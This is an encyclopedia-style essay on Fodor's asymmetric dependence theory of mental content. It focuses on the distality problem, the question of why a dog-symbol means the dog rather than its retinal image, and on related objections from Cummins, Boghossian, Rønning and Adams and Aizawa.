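# Asymmetric dependence theory and the choice between proximal and distal content

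## What are proximal and distal content?

Asymmetric dependence theory is an account of what makes a thought about one thing and not another. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor put it forward in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). It is a causal theory of mental content, on which a thought of dogs is about dogs because dogs cause it. Many other things can also cause that thought, and Fodor proposed that their power to cause it depends on the power of dogs to cause it. A well-known difficulty is that dogs cause thoughts only through intermediaries such as light, the eye and the nerves, which are also causes of the thought. A theory that derives content from causes must therefore explain why the thought is about the dog and not about a state of the thinker's eye.

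Suppose an observer sees a dog on a lawn. Light reflected from the dog forms an image on the observer's retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and a certain group of neurons fires in the observer's brain. Call that pattern of firing "X", and suppose it is the observer's mental symbol for dogs. The symbol is a type, and each occurrence of it is a token. The symbol's content is what it represents. The dog is the distal cause of the token, the thing in the environment at the far end of the causal chain. The retinal image and the nerve signals are proximal causes, which come later in the chain and are nearer the symbol. The retinal image is also a sensory projection, the pattern that a distal thing produces at a sense organ. The content of "X" is distal if "X" means dog, and proximal if it means doggish retinal image.

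The choice also arises in hearing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, when someone hears a dog, the candidates include the sound of barking, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of the stapes, a tiny bone in the ear. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson discusses a visual example in which the candidates are a snake and a snake-shaped impression on the retina.

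Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that ordinary thoughts have distal content. People thought about dogs long before anyone knew that eyes contain retinas. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, do not object to a theory on which some beliefs are about retinal states, but they reject one on which no belief is about the external world. The dispute is over what makes the content distal, and whether causes alone are enough.

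### Why philosophers turned to causes

The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way. Thoughts do not seem to get their content by agreement, since a person can think about proportions without any convention for writing them down. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) set a condition on explanations of that content. They should have the form "R represents S if and only if C", where R is the representation, S is the state of affairs it represents, and the statement of C contains no semantic or intentional terms. Semantic terms are words such as "means", "refers" and "true". Intentional terms are words for states that are themselves about something, such as beliefs, desires and purposes. Fodor worried that meaning might never find a place in the natural order, and explaining meaning by way of more meaning would not address that worry. Paul Grice's account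 of what speakers mean does not meet the condition. On that account, roughly, speakers mean something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that very intention. This may be a good account of speech, but it leaves the content of the intention unexplained.

Fodor knew of only two candidates for C that met the condition, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance hopeless. Resemblance is symmetric, but a dog does not represent the thought that represents it. Resemblance also can't single out an individual, and the concept of this particular tiger applies to only one animal, however many others look just like it. Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation", which did much to start the modern discussion, made a similar point with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks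 as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

Fred Dretske made the causal idea more exact in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) by basing it on a notion of information. According to his definition, which he repeated in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that a condition holds if, given what the receiver already knows, the probability of that condition is 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The connection must be lawful and not a coincidence. A thermometer in one house carries no information about a neighbour's house that happens to be equally warm, since it would have read the same had the neighbour's house been cold.

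Fodor calls the simplest theory of this kind the crude causal theory. On this theory, a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause its tokens, so if dogs reliably cause "X", then "X" means dog.

### Error and the disjunction problem

The crude theory makes mistakes impossible. Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spots means measles, in a sense that rules out falsehood, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Dretske likewise held that there is no such thing as false information. But people often have false thoughts. Fodor traced the problem to the causal relation. If the cause of a token is also the condition under which the token is true, then every token is true, because only things that have actually happened can cause anything.

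The disjunction problem is the problem of saying why "X" means dog and not dog-or-fox when both dogs and foxes cause it. Suppose a fox at the far end of the lawn at dusk causes a token of "X". The natural description is that the observer has mistaken a fox for a dog, but this assumes that "X" means dog. If "X" means dog-or-fox, the observer has made no mistake. If dogs caused ninety of a hundred tokens and foxes caused the other ten, the probability that a dog caused a given token is 0.9, while the probability that a dog or a fox caused it is 1. Dog-or-fox therefore correlates better with "X" than dog does, however rarely foxes cause it.

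Counting only reliable causes does not solve the problem. Cummins (1989) observed in *Covariance II* that some people systematically confuse shrews with mice, so shrews are a perfectly reliable cause of their mouse-symbol. The problem also arises without error. Hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may cause a token of "X" in someone. That person has made no mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* remark, but a theory still has to explain why "X" does not mean dog-or-question-about-Fido.

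Dretske answered by separating learning from later use. During training, a teacher makes sure that only dogs cause "X", which fixes its content as dog, so any fox that later causes "X" causes a false token. Fodor replied that this ignores counterfactual cases. A fox that causes "X" the day after training ends would presumably have caused it the day before, had it wandered past. Dretske's account of information depends on lawful connections, and therefore on such cases, so the training established a connection with dogs or foxes. One could add that the teacher would have corrected the pupil over the fox, but this explanation relies on the teacher's purposes, which the condition on C rules out.

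### The distality problem

Even if an observer recognized dogs perfectly, so that no fox, question or drug could ever produce a token of "X", a problem would remain. The disjunction problem would not arise, because dogs would be the only distal cause of "X". But each dog would still cause "X" by casting a retinal image, and "X" would follow the image at least as reliably as it follows the dog. The distality problem is to explain why "X" means the dog and not an intermediate link such as the image.

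A fox and a dog are rival causes of "X" at the head of separate causal chains. Either can be present without the other, and when a fox alone causes "X", the token is the sort one wants to call false. A dog and its image lie on the same chain and are both present in every successful perception of a dog, so successful perceptions cannot show which of the two "X" means. Unsuccessful perceptions, if anything, support the image. When a fox at dusk casts a doggish image, the image is present without a dog, and the token is true if "X" means doggish image. This proximal content covers both the dog cases and the fox cases without being disjunctive, so excluding contents such as dog-or-fox does not by itself exclude it.

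Dretske's notion of information shows how the difficulty arises. He held that information passes down a chain intact, a rule he called the xerox principle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information about the button. But a belief that the bell is ringing need not include a belief about the button, so Dretske needed a way to pick out one piece of information as the content. According to Cohen's *Information and Content*, Dretske's rule was that a signal's content is the information that is not nested in any other information the signal carries. The rule discards the button press because it is nested in the ringing. Likewise, in the lawn example, if "X" carries information about the retinal image, and the image carries the information that a dog is present,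 then the dog is nested in the image and the rule discards the dog.

Roche and Sober have shown how far apart the two problems lie. They examined theories that fix content by probabilities alone, and the contrast between two of these is instructive. On the first, the content of "X" is whatever makes a token of "X" most probable. This can deal with foxes. If a dog produces "X" with probability 0.72 and a fox with probability 0.1, the figure for dog-or-fox must lie somewhere between them, so dog comes out ahead. But the same theory always fails to prefer the dog to its image. Assume, as Roche and Sober do, that the dog affects "X" only through the image, so that once it is settled whether the image occurred, the dog makes no further difference. Then

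Pr("X" | dog) = Pr("X" | image) × Pr(image | dog) + Pr("X" | no image) × Pr(no image | dog).

The right-hand side is an average of the probability of "X" with the image and its probability without the image, weighted by how often a dog casts the image, so it cannot exceed the larger of those two probabilities. For example, if the image produces "X" with probability 0.9, "X" never occurs without the image, and a dog casts the image with probability 0.8, then the probability of "X" is 0.72 given a dog and 0.9 given the image.

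On the second theory, the content is whatever is most probable given that "X" has occurred. This can favour the dog over its retinal image, for instance where dogs cast different images on different occasions and no single image accompanies "X" as often as a dog does. But it cannot favour the dog over a dog-or-fox, which is present whenever a dog is and so is never less probable. Roche and Sober combined their basic theories into 240 hybrids, and none solved both problems, even though a theory passed if it gave the right answer on just one assignment of probabilities. The result does not apply directly to Fodor's theory, which relies on which causal laws depend on which others, because probabilities alone do not contain that information. It does show that a theory's success in excluding foxes from the content is no evidence that it also excludes retinal images.

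### Normal conditions

An older proposal for separating the dog from its competitors counts only what causes "X" under normal conditions. Stampe's example was a tree stump. The number of rings represents the tree's age because a tree adds exactly one ring in a normal year, even though a drought can prevent a ring from forming. For the observer on the lawn, normal conditions are good light, a short distance, a clear line of sight and a brain that is working normally. The proposal therefore excludes foxes at dusk, LSD and electrodes in the skull.

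Ideal viewing conditions do not rule out the retinal image as the content of "X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even under the best possible viewing conditions, both dogs and retinal projections of dogs lead to tokens of "X". Better light cannot remove the image from the causal chain, because it works by producing a clearer image of the dog on the retina. The closer conditions are to ideal, the more reliably dog, image and symbol occur together, and the less there is to distinguish the dog from the image as the content of "X".

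The proposal is also weaker than it looks, even on its own terms, as Fodor argued using the example of a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. If either is held fixed, the diameter varies with the other, and nothing about the coin determines which temperature it represents and which is a background condition. The answer is obvious for a thermometer only because people made thermometers for a purpose. Some philosophers have hoped to find purposes in nature, and say that natural selection gave certain neurons the function of registering dogs because dogs, not retinal images, matter to an animal's survival. Fodor came to doubt that selection draws such fine distinctions, because a rabbit that freezes at anything that looks like a dog escapes dogs just as well.

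It is also hard to say which conditions are normal for forming a belief without first knowing what the belief is about. Cohen compares the belief that there is an aardvark in the room with the belief that there is a paramecium. The best conditions for forming the first exclude looking through a microscope, while the best conditions for forming the second require it. The same problem arises for "X". Daylight and a clear view are good conditions for detecting dogs, but they don't especially matter for detecting a doggish pattern on one's own retina, since a fox in fog can produce the same pattern. Anyone who chooses daylight and a clear view as the normal conditions has therefore already assumed that "X" means dog.

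Cummins added that a theorist can avoid all semantic terms and still explain nothing. He drew a comparison with caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be. One can define caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, without using the word "heat", and still not know what caloric is. A condition on content must therefore be free of semantic terms and also show why a symbol that meets it should mean what it does. In his 1987 proposal, Fodor drops the search for privileged circumstances and compares causal laws, asking which of them would survive if another failed. The proposal is stated only in terms of causes, laws and the dependence of one law on another, though critics have questioned whether it too assumes meaning at some point.

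## What does Fodor's condition require?

Fodor gave his condition its fullest form in 1990, in the essay "A Theory of Content, II". A symbol "X" means X if it meets these requirements:

- Law: it is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
- Actual history: Xs have actually caused some "X"s.
- Dependence: if Ys, which are not Xs, actually cause "X"s because they are Ys, then the law connecting Ys with "X" depends asymmetrically on the law connecting Xs with "X".
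- Synchrony: this dependence holds among the laws at one time, whatever the order in which the thinker acquired them.

According to Cohen, Fodor's 1990 essay has three numbered conditions (law, actual history and dependence) and mentions synchrony in a note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes synchrony among the conditions but omits actual history.

Asymmetric dependence is a relation between two laws. On Cohen's definition, the law connecting foxes with "X" depends asymmetrically on the law connecting dogs with "X" if (i) foxes would not cause "X" if dogs did not, and (ii) dogs would still cause "X" if foxes did not. If the laws for all the other causes of "X" depend in this way on the law for dogs, then "X" means dog, and Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* calls dogs the symbol's asymmetric dependence base.

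A law, for Fodor, is a generalization that holds other things being equal, not an equation of physics. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, compares Fodor's laws with those of geology. A geologist may say that rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another, other things being equal, and the claim can explain a good deal despite its exceptions. Dogs likewise cause "X" only other things being equal, so a dog that passes unseen in the dark is not a counterexample. Putnam thinks the connection is even weaker, and that dogs merely cause "X" often, or more often than any other one kind of thing does. That reading would have difficulty with someone whose thoughts of dogs come mostly from novels. Fodor does not seem to need it, because his argument depends on what dogs have the power to cause, not on how often they cause it.

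The words "because they are Ys" (Fodor wrote "qua Ys") exclude properties that happen to accompany a cause. A wet fox may cause "X", but it does so because of its shape and colouring. No law connects wet things with "X", so there is nothing that has to depend on the law for dogs.

### From the 1987 version to the 1990 version

The idea of dependence goes back to *Psychosemantics*. In Cummins's account of that version in *Covariance II*, the crude causal theory in effect required that all dogs, and only dogs, cause "X", and neither requirement was met. Fodor used dependence to fix the "only" requirement, since it lets foxes cause "X" without being part of its content. For "all", he argued that it is enough for "X" to track dogs reliably through some mechanism that responds to the physical traces dogs leave on the senses. The theorist need not describe how the mechanism works, even if it draws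 inferences. Cummins likened this step to defining caloric. In the 1990 version, the law requirement handles the "all" problem, because a law that holds other things being equal allows for dogs that nobody notices.

By 1990 Fodor had also come to stress what he called the robustness of meaning. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, illustrates it with someone who is thinking about old westerns and suddenly thinks of horses. No horse caused the thought, but it is still about horses. Fodor held that explaining robustness and solving the disjunction problem are the same task, since both require separating the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from its many other causes.

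This is why he is dissatisfied with theories based on normal conditions or on a training period. Such theories depend on a situation in which only dogs could cause "X". But one thought prompts another even when the thinker's eyes, brain and surroundings are all in good order, so dogs are not the only cause of "X" in normal conditions. Fodor's condition allows "X" to have any number of causes at the same time and in the same conditions, and concerns only how the laws linking those causes to "X" are related.

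### Dogs, foxes and a question about Fido

One finds a symbol's dependence base by supposing that each law fails in turn and recording which others still hold. In the lawn example, foxes cause "X" only because they look like dogs to the observer. If dogs lost the power to cause "X", foxes would lose it too. But if the observer learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would no longer cause "X" and dogs still would.

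| Law supposed to fail | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Do foxes still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs cause "X" | No | No |
| Foxes cause "X" | Yes | No |

If the dog law fails, the fox law fails too, but the dog law survives the failure of the fox law. Dogs are therefore the dependence base, so "X" means dog, and the token that the fox caused at dusk is false. The "No" for foxes in the top row depends on the assumption that dogs lose their power to cause "X" because doggish looks no longer produce it, not because dogs come to look different. Cummins attacked this assumption.

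The same procedure applies to the disjunctive property of being a dog or a fox. It also applies to the question "What kind of animal is Fido?", which brings "X" to mind in someone who knows that Fido is a dog.

| Law supposed to fail | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Do dogs and foxes alike still cause "X"? | Does the question still cause "X"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs cause "X" | No | No | No |
| Dogs or foxes cause "X" | Yes | No | Yes |
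| The question causes "X" | Yes | Yes | No |

If dogs did not cause "X", foxes would not either, and the law that dogs or foxes cause "X" would fail. But that law can also fail while dogs still cause "X", because foxes might stop causing it. The link between the question and "X" depends on dogs in the same way. Someone who had never heard of Fido would not think of a dog on hearing the question, but could still recognize one. If dogs had no connection with "X", however, there would be no reason for a question about a dog to produce it. Only the failure of the law that dogs cause "X" would make all the other laws fail, so the others depend on it.

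The condition applies equally to the fox and the question, although only the fox leads the observer into a mistake. The observer uses the symbol differently in the two cases. Cohen notes that Fodor distinguished labelling uses, such as "that is an aardvark", from uses such as "an aardvark is a beautiful animal", which need not be about whatever caused them. The observer applies "X" to the animal on the lawn, which is not a dog, but does not apply "X" to the question. The dependence fixes what "X" means, but whether a given token is an error also depends on what the thinker applies it to.

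Fodor wanted to allow some disjunctive symbols. According to Cummins, if As and Bs both cause a symbol and neither connection depends on the other, then the symbol means A-or-B. The 1990 wording gives this result only when its "qua" is taken into account. Suppose that dogs and foxes cause a shepherd's symbol for animals that worry sheep, and that neither connection depends on the other. If a separate law connected dogs, as dogs, with the symbol, it would still hold if the fox law failed and the law about dogs or foxes therefore failed too. The dog law would then not depend on the disjunctive law, so the dependence requirement would not be met. The symbol can mean dog-or-fox only if dogs cause it because they are dogs-or-foxes, and not because they are dogs.

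### Why the relation holds between laws

The power of foxes in general to cause "X" depends on the power of dogs to cause it. Laws state such powers, so the dependence holds between laws rather than between particular events. Suppose that a fox caused a token of "X" on Tuesday. The observer would have made the same mistake if the neighbour's dog had stayed indoors on Monday, and the same is true of every other dog the observer has seen recently. A token caused by a fox therefore need not depend on any particular token caused by a dog.

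Fodor's wording varies between a dependence among tokens and a dependence among laws. Rønning quotes a first approximation on which there being "cow" tokens caused by cats depends on there being "cow" tokens caused by cows. Boghossian quotes a nearly identical passage in which the law that cats cause "cow" tokens depends on the law that cows cause them. The numbered conditions of 1990 begin with a law, and the version about laws is the better guide to the theory. Laws also cover cases that have not happened, such as the fox that would have caused "X" if it had wandered past during Dretske's training period.

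### Why the dependence must be synchronic

One connection can exist because of an earlier one without depending on it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pavlov's conditioning experiments. Food makes a dog salivate, and after enough pairings with food, a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, whereas food would have had it without any bell. If history counted, the bell's law would depend asymmetrically on the food's law, and the dog's salivation would mean food. But salivation is not a thought and cannot be false. The synchronic requirement blocks this result because the bell's law does not currently depend on the food's law. If food suddenly stopped making the trained dog salivate, the bell would still do so at that moment, though it might lose its effect after many rings without food.

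Learning raises a similar difficulty. Suppose someone acquires the symbol "X" only by seeing foxes and then applies it to dogs. Dogs would not have caused "X" if foxes had not caused it first, so a historical reading would make foxes the base. Cohen describes a more ordinary case where a child learns about aardvarks entirely from pictures. Aardvarks would not now cause the child's symbol if pictures had not caused it earlier. Fodor held that once the child has the symbol, the dependence runs the other way, because pictures of aardvarks would not cause it unless aardvarks did.

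Cummins doubted this reply and gave a harder case. The children of a tribe must learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognize one, though she knows that only mice work in the potion. Shrews cause her symbol only because the training is for catching mice, and mice would cause it only because she has trained on shrews, so historically each connection depends on the other. Fodor answered that her current dispositions make the connection with mice primary. Cummins called this answer "rather ad hoc".

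The charge is not quite fair to the synchronic requirement, which Fodor needed anyway to handle the bell. But the requirement does not obviously help with Broomhilda. At present she responds to mice and shrews in the same way, so it is unclear why breaking the link between mice and her symbol should also break the link between shrews and her symbol, but not vice versa. The two animals differ for her only because she knows that just one of them works in the potion, and it takes a further argument to show that this knowledge makes one law depend on the other.

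### A sufficient condition

Fodor claimed that his requirements are sufficient for a symbol to have the content they assign to it, but he did not claim that they are necessary. In a passage that Cohen quotes, he wrote that he needed only to show that "X" would mean such and such if certain conditions held, not that those conditions hold whenever "X" means such and such.

This aim is modest because Fodor was asking whether meaning could have a place in a physical world at all. Rønning quotes a comparison from Fodor's later book *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Geologists are entitled to talk about mountains so long as nothing in principle prevents someone from giving naturalistic sufficient conditions for something physical to be a mountain. If there is one clear way for a physical state to have content, then the existence of content is no longer a mystery, even if there are other ways. Boghossian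 understands the project similarly, and argues that without such a condition, the claim that physical facts guarantee facts about meaning would be unintelligible. It would link configurations of molecules with beliefs about composers without giving any idea of how the molecules could determine the beliefs.

Fodor claims that his requirements are sufficient for content, so a state that meets all of them but has no content, or the wrong one, would refute the theory. A symbol that has content but fails one of the requirements is not a counterexample. This is why the bell and the food mattered so much to Fodor, and why the theory has to be about laws relating a single symbol to its causes. Asymmetric dependence in general is very common. Rønning points out that riding a bicycle depends asymmetrically on having one, but riding a bicycle does not mean having one. He concludes that Fodor did not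 do enough to show that his narrower condition avoids attributing meaning to almost everything.

The claim also allowed Fodor to discuss hypothetical thinkers whose symbols meet the condition by stipulation. Greenberg, in *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, argues that Fodor was not entitled to this. Fodor's laws concern the symbols of an individual thinker, so Greenberg holds that we must consider whether the laws for actual thinkers stand in the required relations. Fodor could accept that actual thinkers fail the test and still say he has shown how content is possible. But he would then have no account of why the observer on the lawn is thinking about a dog, the kind of fact that made a causal theory attractive.

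### The possible-worlds reading

A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Philosophers often use possible worlds to evaluate conditionals such as "if foxes did not cause 'X', dogs still would". They take the worlds where foxes do not cause "X", pick out those most like the actual world, and check whether dogs cause "X" in them.

On a simple version of Fodor's theory, as Boghossian expounds it, "X" means dog if there are worlds in which dogs cause "X" and foxes do not, and no worlds in which foxes cause "X" and dogs do not. This cannot be right, since in some worlds the observer's brain uses the same pattern of firing as a symbol for foxes. The formulation that Boghossian quotes from Fodor therefore requires that some world in which only dogs cause "X" be nearer to the actual world than any world in which something else causes "X" and dogs do not. If dogs and foxes are the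 only causes in question, a single lesson in recognizing foxes would produce a world in which only dogs cause "X". To produce one in which foxes cause "X" and dogs do not, someone would presumably have to retrain the observer from the beginning.

This comparison is weaker than the pair of conditionals that define asymmetric dependence. Suppose that the nearest world in which only dogs cause "X" is very near, the nearest in which only foxes do is further away, and the nearest in which neither does is further still. The comparison favours dogs. But in the nearest world where dogs do not cause "X", foxes still do, so it is false that foxes would stop causing "X" if dogs did. For both conditionals to be true, the nearest world in which neither animal causes "X" must lie between the other two in distance. So the result depends on the order of the worlds, and critics have disputed which ones are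 closest.

Fodor had reservations about analysing laws as counterfactuals, and counterfactuals as claims about possible worlds. He thought this was the sort of reduction that is "always blowing up in philosophers' faces". In a passage that Rønning quotes, he was inclined to regard relations of law between properties as more basic than counterfactual truths about individuals. He also thought that one can know that two properties are related by law without knowing which counterfactuals are true as a result. On this view, the tables above are evidence about which laws depend on which, but they do not define the dependence.

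Fodor himself used counterfactuals and possible worlds for want of anything better, and Boghossian took this as licence to set the reservations about them aside. There is good reason to do so. As Cohen observes, the proposed counterexamples are already hard to assess because it is unclear how to understand the conditionals, and they become harder still to assess if the dependence is a basic fact that no conditional defines. Fodor's theory would then be harder to refute, but his readers would also find it harder to tell whether the dependence holds in a given case.

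### The requirement of actual history

The actual-history requirement bears on things a thinker cannot tell apart. In Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Suppose a woman on Earth has a symbol "W", which water causes. XYZ has never caused a token of "W" in her, but it would if she travelled to Twin Earth. Since she cannot distinguish the two liquids, neither could lose the power to cause "W" unless the other lost it too. The dependence is symmetric, so water is not the base, and the obvious candidate for the content of "W" is water-or-XYZ. Yet people who know no chemistry seem able to think about water, and not about a disjunction that includes a substance they have never met. If a theory implies that a symbol can never mean one thing and exclude another that the thinker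 could not distinguish from it, the theory is open to the charge of verificationism, which ties what a thought means to what the thinker could find out. Rønning discusses the actual-history requirement in connection with this charge.

The requirement rules out XYZ as the content of "W", because XYZ has caused none of the woman's tokens. The dependence requirement also needs the word "actually", which limits the laws that must depend on the law for water to those for things that actually cause "W". The law for XYZ therefore doesn't prevent water from being the content. The disjunction water-or-XYZ is harder to exclude, since every sample of water is also a sample of water-or-XYZ. To exclude it, Fodor has to say that water causes "W" because it is water and not because it is water-or-XYZ.

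The actual-history requirement helps only with look-alikes that the thinker has not met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a time when people could not distinguish two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and took both to be jade. Both minerals had caused people's symbol for jade, so both meet the requirement. If either had lost the power to cause the symbol, the other would have lost it too, so neither is the dependence base. On the Encyclopedia's analysis, jade itself is not the base either, since the law for jade would fail along with the law for either mineral.

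The requirement leaves the content of some symbols unexplained. Putnam raised the example of witches, who have never caused anyone to think of a witch because there are none. He expected Fodor to reply that witches would cause such thoughts if they existed. That reply might satisfy the law requirement, though Putnam doubted even this, but it cannot satisfy a requirement about what has actually happened. The child who knows aardvarks only from pictures has a symbol that fails this requirement too, until she meets a real aardvark. Neither case refutes Fodor's condition, because the condition is only sufficient. The requirement also doesn't rule out the retinal image as the content of the observer's "X", since a retinal image has actually caused a token every time the observer has recognized a dog by sight.

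## Does a single sensory route make the symbol mean the sensory signal?

The objection that Fodor's condition selects the retinal image is easiest to follow if dogs affect an observer in only one way. Ordinary observers can see a dog from many angles, and can hear and smell it too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes, while granting that this is unrealistic, that a single visual projection carries the whole connection between dogs and "X". Every dog that causes "X" then casts the same retinal image, which causes "X". The law connecting dogs with "X" therefore consists of two shorter laws, one from dogs to the image and the other from the image to "X".

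### The argument for the retinal image

Boghossian sets out the objection for cows, and it has two premises. No cow causes a token of the cow-symbol except by producing some proximal projection, and such a projection would be enough to cause the token even if no cow had produced it. In the single-route case these become:

- Dogs cause "X" only by casting the image. If the image lost its power to cause "X", dogs would therefore lose theirs.
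- The image causes "X" whatever has produced it. If dogs stopped casting the image, they would stop causing "X", but the image would go on causing it.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose that all dogs came to look like sheep. They would no longer cause the observer to think "X", but a fox at dusk or an old photograph of a spaniel might still produce the doglike image, and so cause "X". The law connecting dogs to "X" therefore fails whenever the law connecting the image to "X" fails, but the image law can hold when the dog law does not. This asymmetric dependence is the reverse of what the theory requires if "X" is to mean dog.

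The retinal image must also meet Fodor's other requirements. It meets the law requirement more easily than the dog does, since a dog may pass unseen, whereas fog, distance and hedges can no longer block an image that is already on the retina. It meets the actual-history requirement because such an image has occurred in every successful sighting. The dependence is also synchronic, because if the image lost its power to cause "X", dogs would lose theirs at the same time. In the case of Pavlov's bell, by contrast, the dependence is only historical.

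For "X" to mean the doggish image, every other actual cause of "X" must depend on the image, not just dogs. The fox at dusk is an easy case because it causes "X" by casting the same image. The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" is harder because it is heard and casts no doggish image. But the argument that the question depends on dogs began by supposing that doggish looks have no connection with "X", which means supposing that the law linking the image to "X" has failed. Anyone who accepts that argument should accept, on the same grounds, that the question depends on the image.

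Only the image therefore meets all the requirements. The image is not a dog, and it causes "X" because of its pattern, so "X" could mean dog only if the law for the image depended asymmetrically on the law for dogs. Fodor also cannot let the symbol have both contents. If dog and image were both dependence bases, each law would have to survive the failure of the other and also fail with it. The condition thus gives "X" the content doggish image, so the token that the fox caused at dusk is true.

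The argument that "X" does not mean dog is stronger than the argument that it means the image. For "X" to mean dog, dogs would have to keep causing "X" after the image had stopped doing so, which is impossible with only one route, however the laws fail. For "X" to mean the image, the image must keep causing "X" when dogs do not. This holds if dogs change their looks but not if the observer's brain changes, so the result depends on which change counts as breaking the law that dogs cause "X". If only the brain change counts, the laws for dogs and the image fail together, neither depends asymmetrically on the other, and the theory assigns "X" no content.

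### Why the argument does not stop at the eye

Fodor applied the same test to a chain of causes. Fire causes smoke, and smoke causes people to use the symbol "smoke", so tokens of "smoke" carry information about both fire and smoke. To explain why "smoke" does not mean fire, he argued in a 1990 passage that Rønning quotes that if the connection between fire and smoke were broken, smoke would still cause "smoke", but if the connection between smoke and "smoke" were broken, fire would no longer cause "smoke". The test therefore selects the nearer cause, which is the right result in this case.

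Rønning suspects a misprint in this passage, and thinks Fodor meant to write of breaking the connection between fire and the symbol "smoke", not between fire and smoke. As printed, Fodor breaks the more distant law, from fire to "smoke", at its first link, just as the objection does when it changes the way dogs look. But the correction would not help Fodor much. If fire causes "smoke" only by way of smoke, and smoke keeps its power to cause "smoke", the only way to stop fire from causing "smoke" is to stop it from producing smoke.

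In that passage Fodor was concerned with fire and smoke, and he did not extend the test to links inside a perceiver. But nothing in the test limits it to links outside the body. In the chain that runs from the dog to the retinal image, then to a signal in the optic nerve, and then to "X", each link can fail while the others hold.

| Link that fails | Do dogs still cause "X"? | Does the image still cause "X"? | Does the nerve signal still cause "X"? |
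|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Image to nerve signal | No | No | Yes |
| Nerve signal to "X" | No | No | No |

Dogs cause "X" only if all three links hold, the image only if the last two do, and the signal only if the last one does. The law for dogs therefore depends asymmetrically on the law for the image, which depends asymmetrically on the law for the signal. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length. A cause can produce "X" only if every link after it holds, so the law for each cause depends asymmetrically on the law for the next. The dependence base is the last cause before the symbol, perhaps the arrival of a certain volley of impulses at the neurons whose firing is "X". An extra stage between the optic nerve and "X" would therefore replace the nerve signal as the base. If the process in the brain is continuous, so that there is always a later stage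 between any given stage and "X", there is no last cause and hence no base.

If "X" meant the sensory signal that immediately causes it, the observer could hardly apply it wrongly. Foxes, dogs and photographs would all produce "X" through the same signal, so the signal would have occurred whenever the observer applied "X" on seeing something. The crude causal theory also ruled out error, but by counting every cause as part of the content. On a single route, asymmetric dependence rules it out because the content is the one cause that is always present.

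The question about Fido, however, may reach the neurons by a path that avoids the optic nerve. It was plausible that the question would stop producing "X" if doggish looks meant nothing to the observer, but it is much less plausible that it would stop if a particular signal in the optic nerve no longer had its usual effect. If the question would still produce "X", the nerve signal fails the dependence requirement, and the only remaining candidate is some later event through which both paths run. If there is no such event, nothing in the chain meets the condition, and the content is not dog in either case.

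### Does robustness block the collapse?

Fodor saw that laws often depend asymmetrically on the mechanisms that implement them, and he did not want every such mechanism to generate meaning. Rønning's account of the discussion uses a case in which A causes D through a mechanism in which B causes C. The law connecting A with D can fail while the mechanism still works, but the law cannot hold if the mechanism fails. It would be absurd to conclude from this that C means B. Fodor replied that asymmetric dependence is meant to explain how tokens of one type can have many different causes and still mean the same thing. A dependence that does not serve this purpose is the wrong sort to produce content.

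In the lawn example, the dog causes the image, the image causes the nerve signal, and the signal causes the symbol "X". Fodor's reply excludes the law that the image causes the nerve signal, since that law is not about what causes tokens of "X". But the image also causes "X", by way of the signal, and the law linking them competes directly with the law linking dogs to "X". Dogs and images both belong to the varied set of causes that Fodor's theory is supposed to sort. As Rønning points out, asymmetric dependence can only distinguish between laws that have the same effect, and both of these laws have "X" as their effect.

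A stronger appeal to robustness uses a requirement that two critics of the theory, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, took Fodor to have left implicit, namely that things other than Xs cause some tokens of "X". Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, attributes the suggestion to their 1992 paper *"X" Means X*. On an easy reading, the last cause before "X", a volley of impulses, meets this requirement, because dogs are not volleys and dogs cause "X". On a stricter reading, some tokens must occur without any X among their causes. The volley then fails, since no token occurs without it. This would prevent "X" from meaning the volley, but "X" still would not mean dog. The volley would still be an actual cause of "X" whose law does not depend on the law for dogs, so the dog would still fail the dependence requirement, and the observer's symbol would have no content.

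### Electrodes, drugs and blows to the head

Some causes of "X" bypass the senses. Adams and Aizawa called the trouble these causes make for Fodor the Pathologies Problem in *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"* (1993). In a passage that Uslu quotes, they imagine microelectrodes in a person's brain that fire in just the right sequence to start the pattern of activity that constitutes the person's symbol for cows. A blow to the head, a hallucinatory drug, a brain tumour or a chemical imbalance might do the same.

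An electrode that makes the neurons of "X" fire in the right pattern produces a token of "X" because of its position and the current it delivers. If dogs lost their power to cause "X", foxes would lose theirs too, on Fodor's account, but the electrode would not. The electrode is therefore an actual cause of "X" whose law does not depend on the law for dogs, so dogs fail the dependence requirement.

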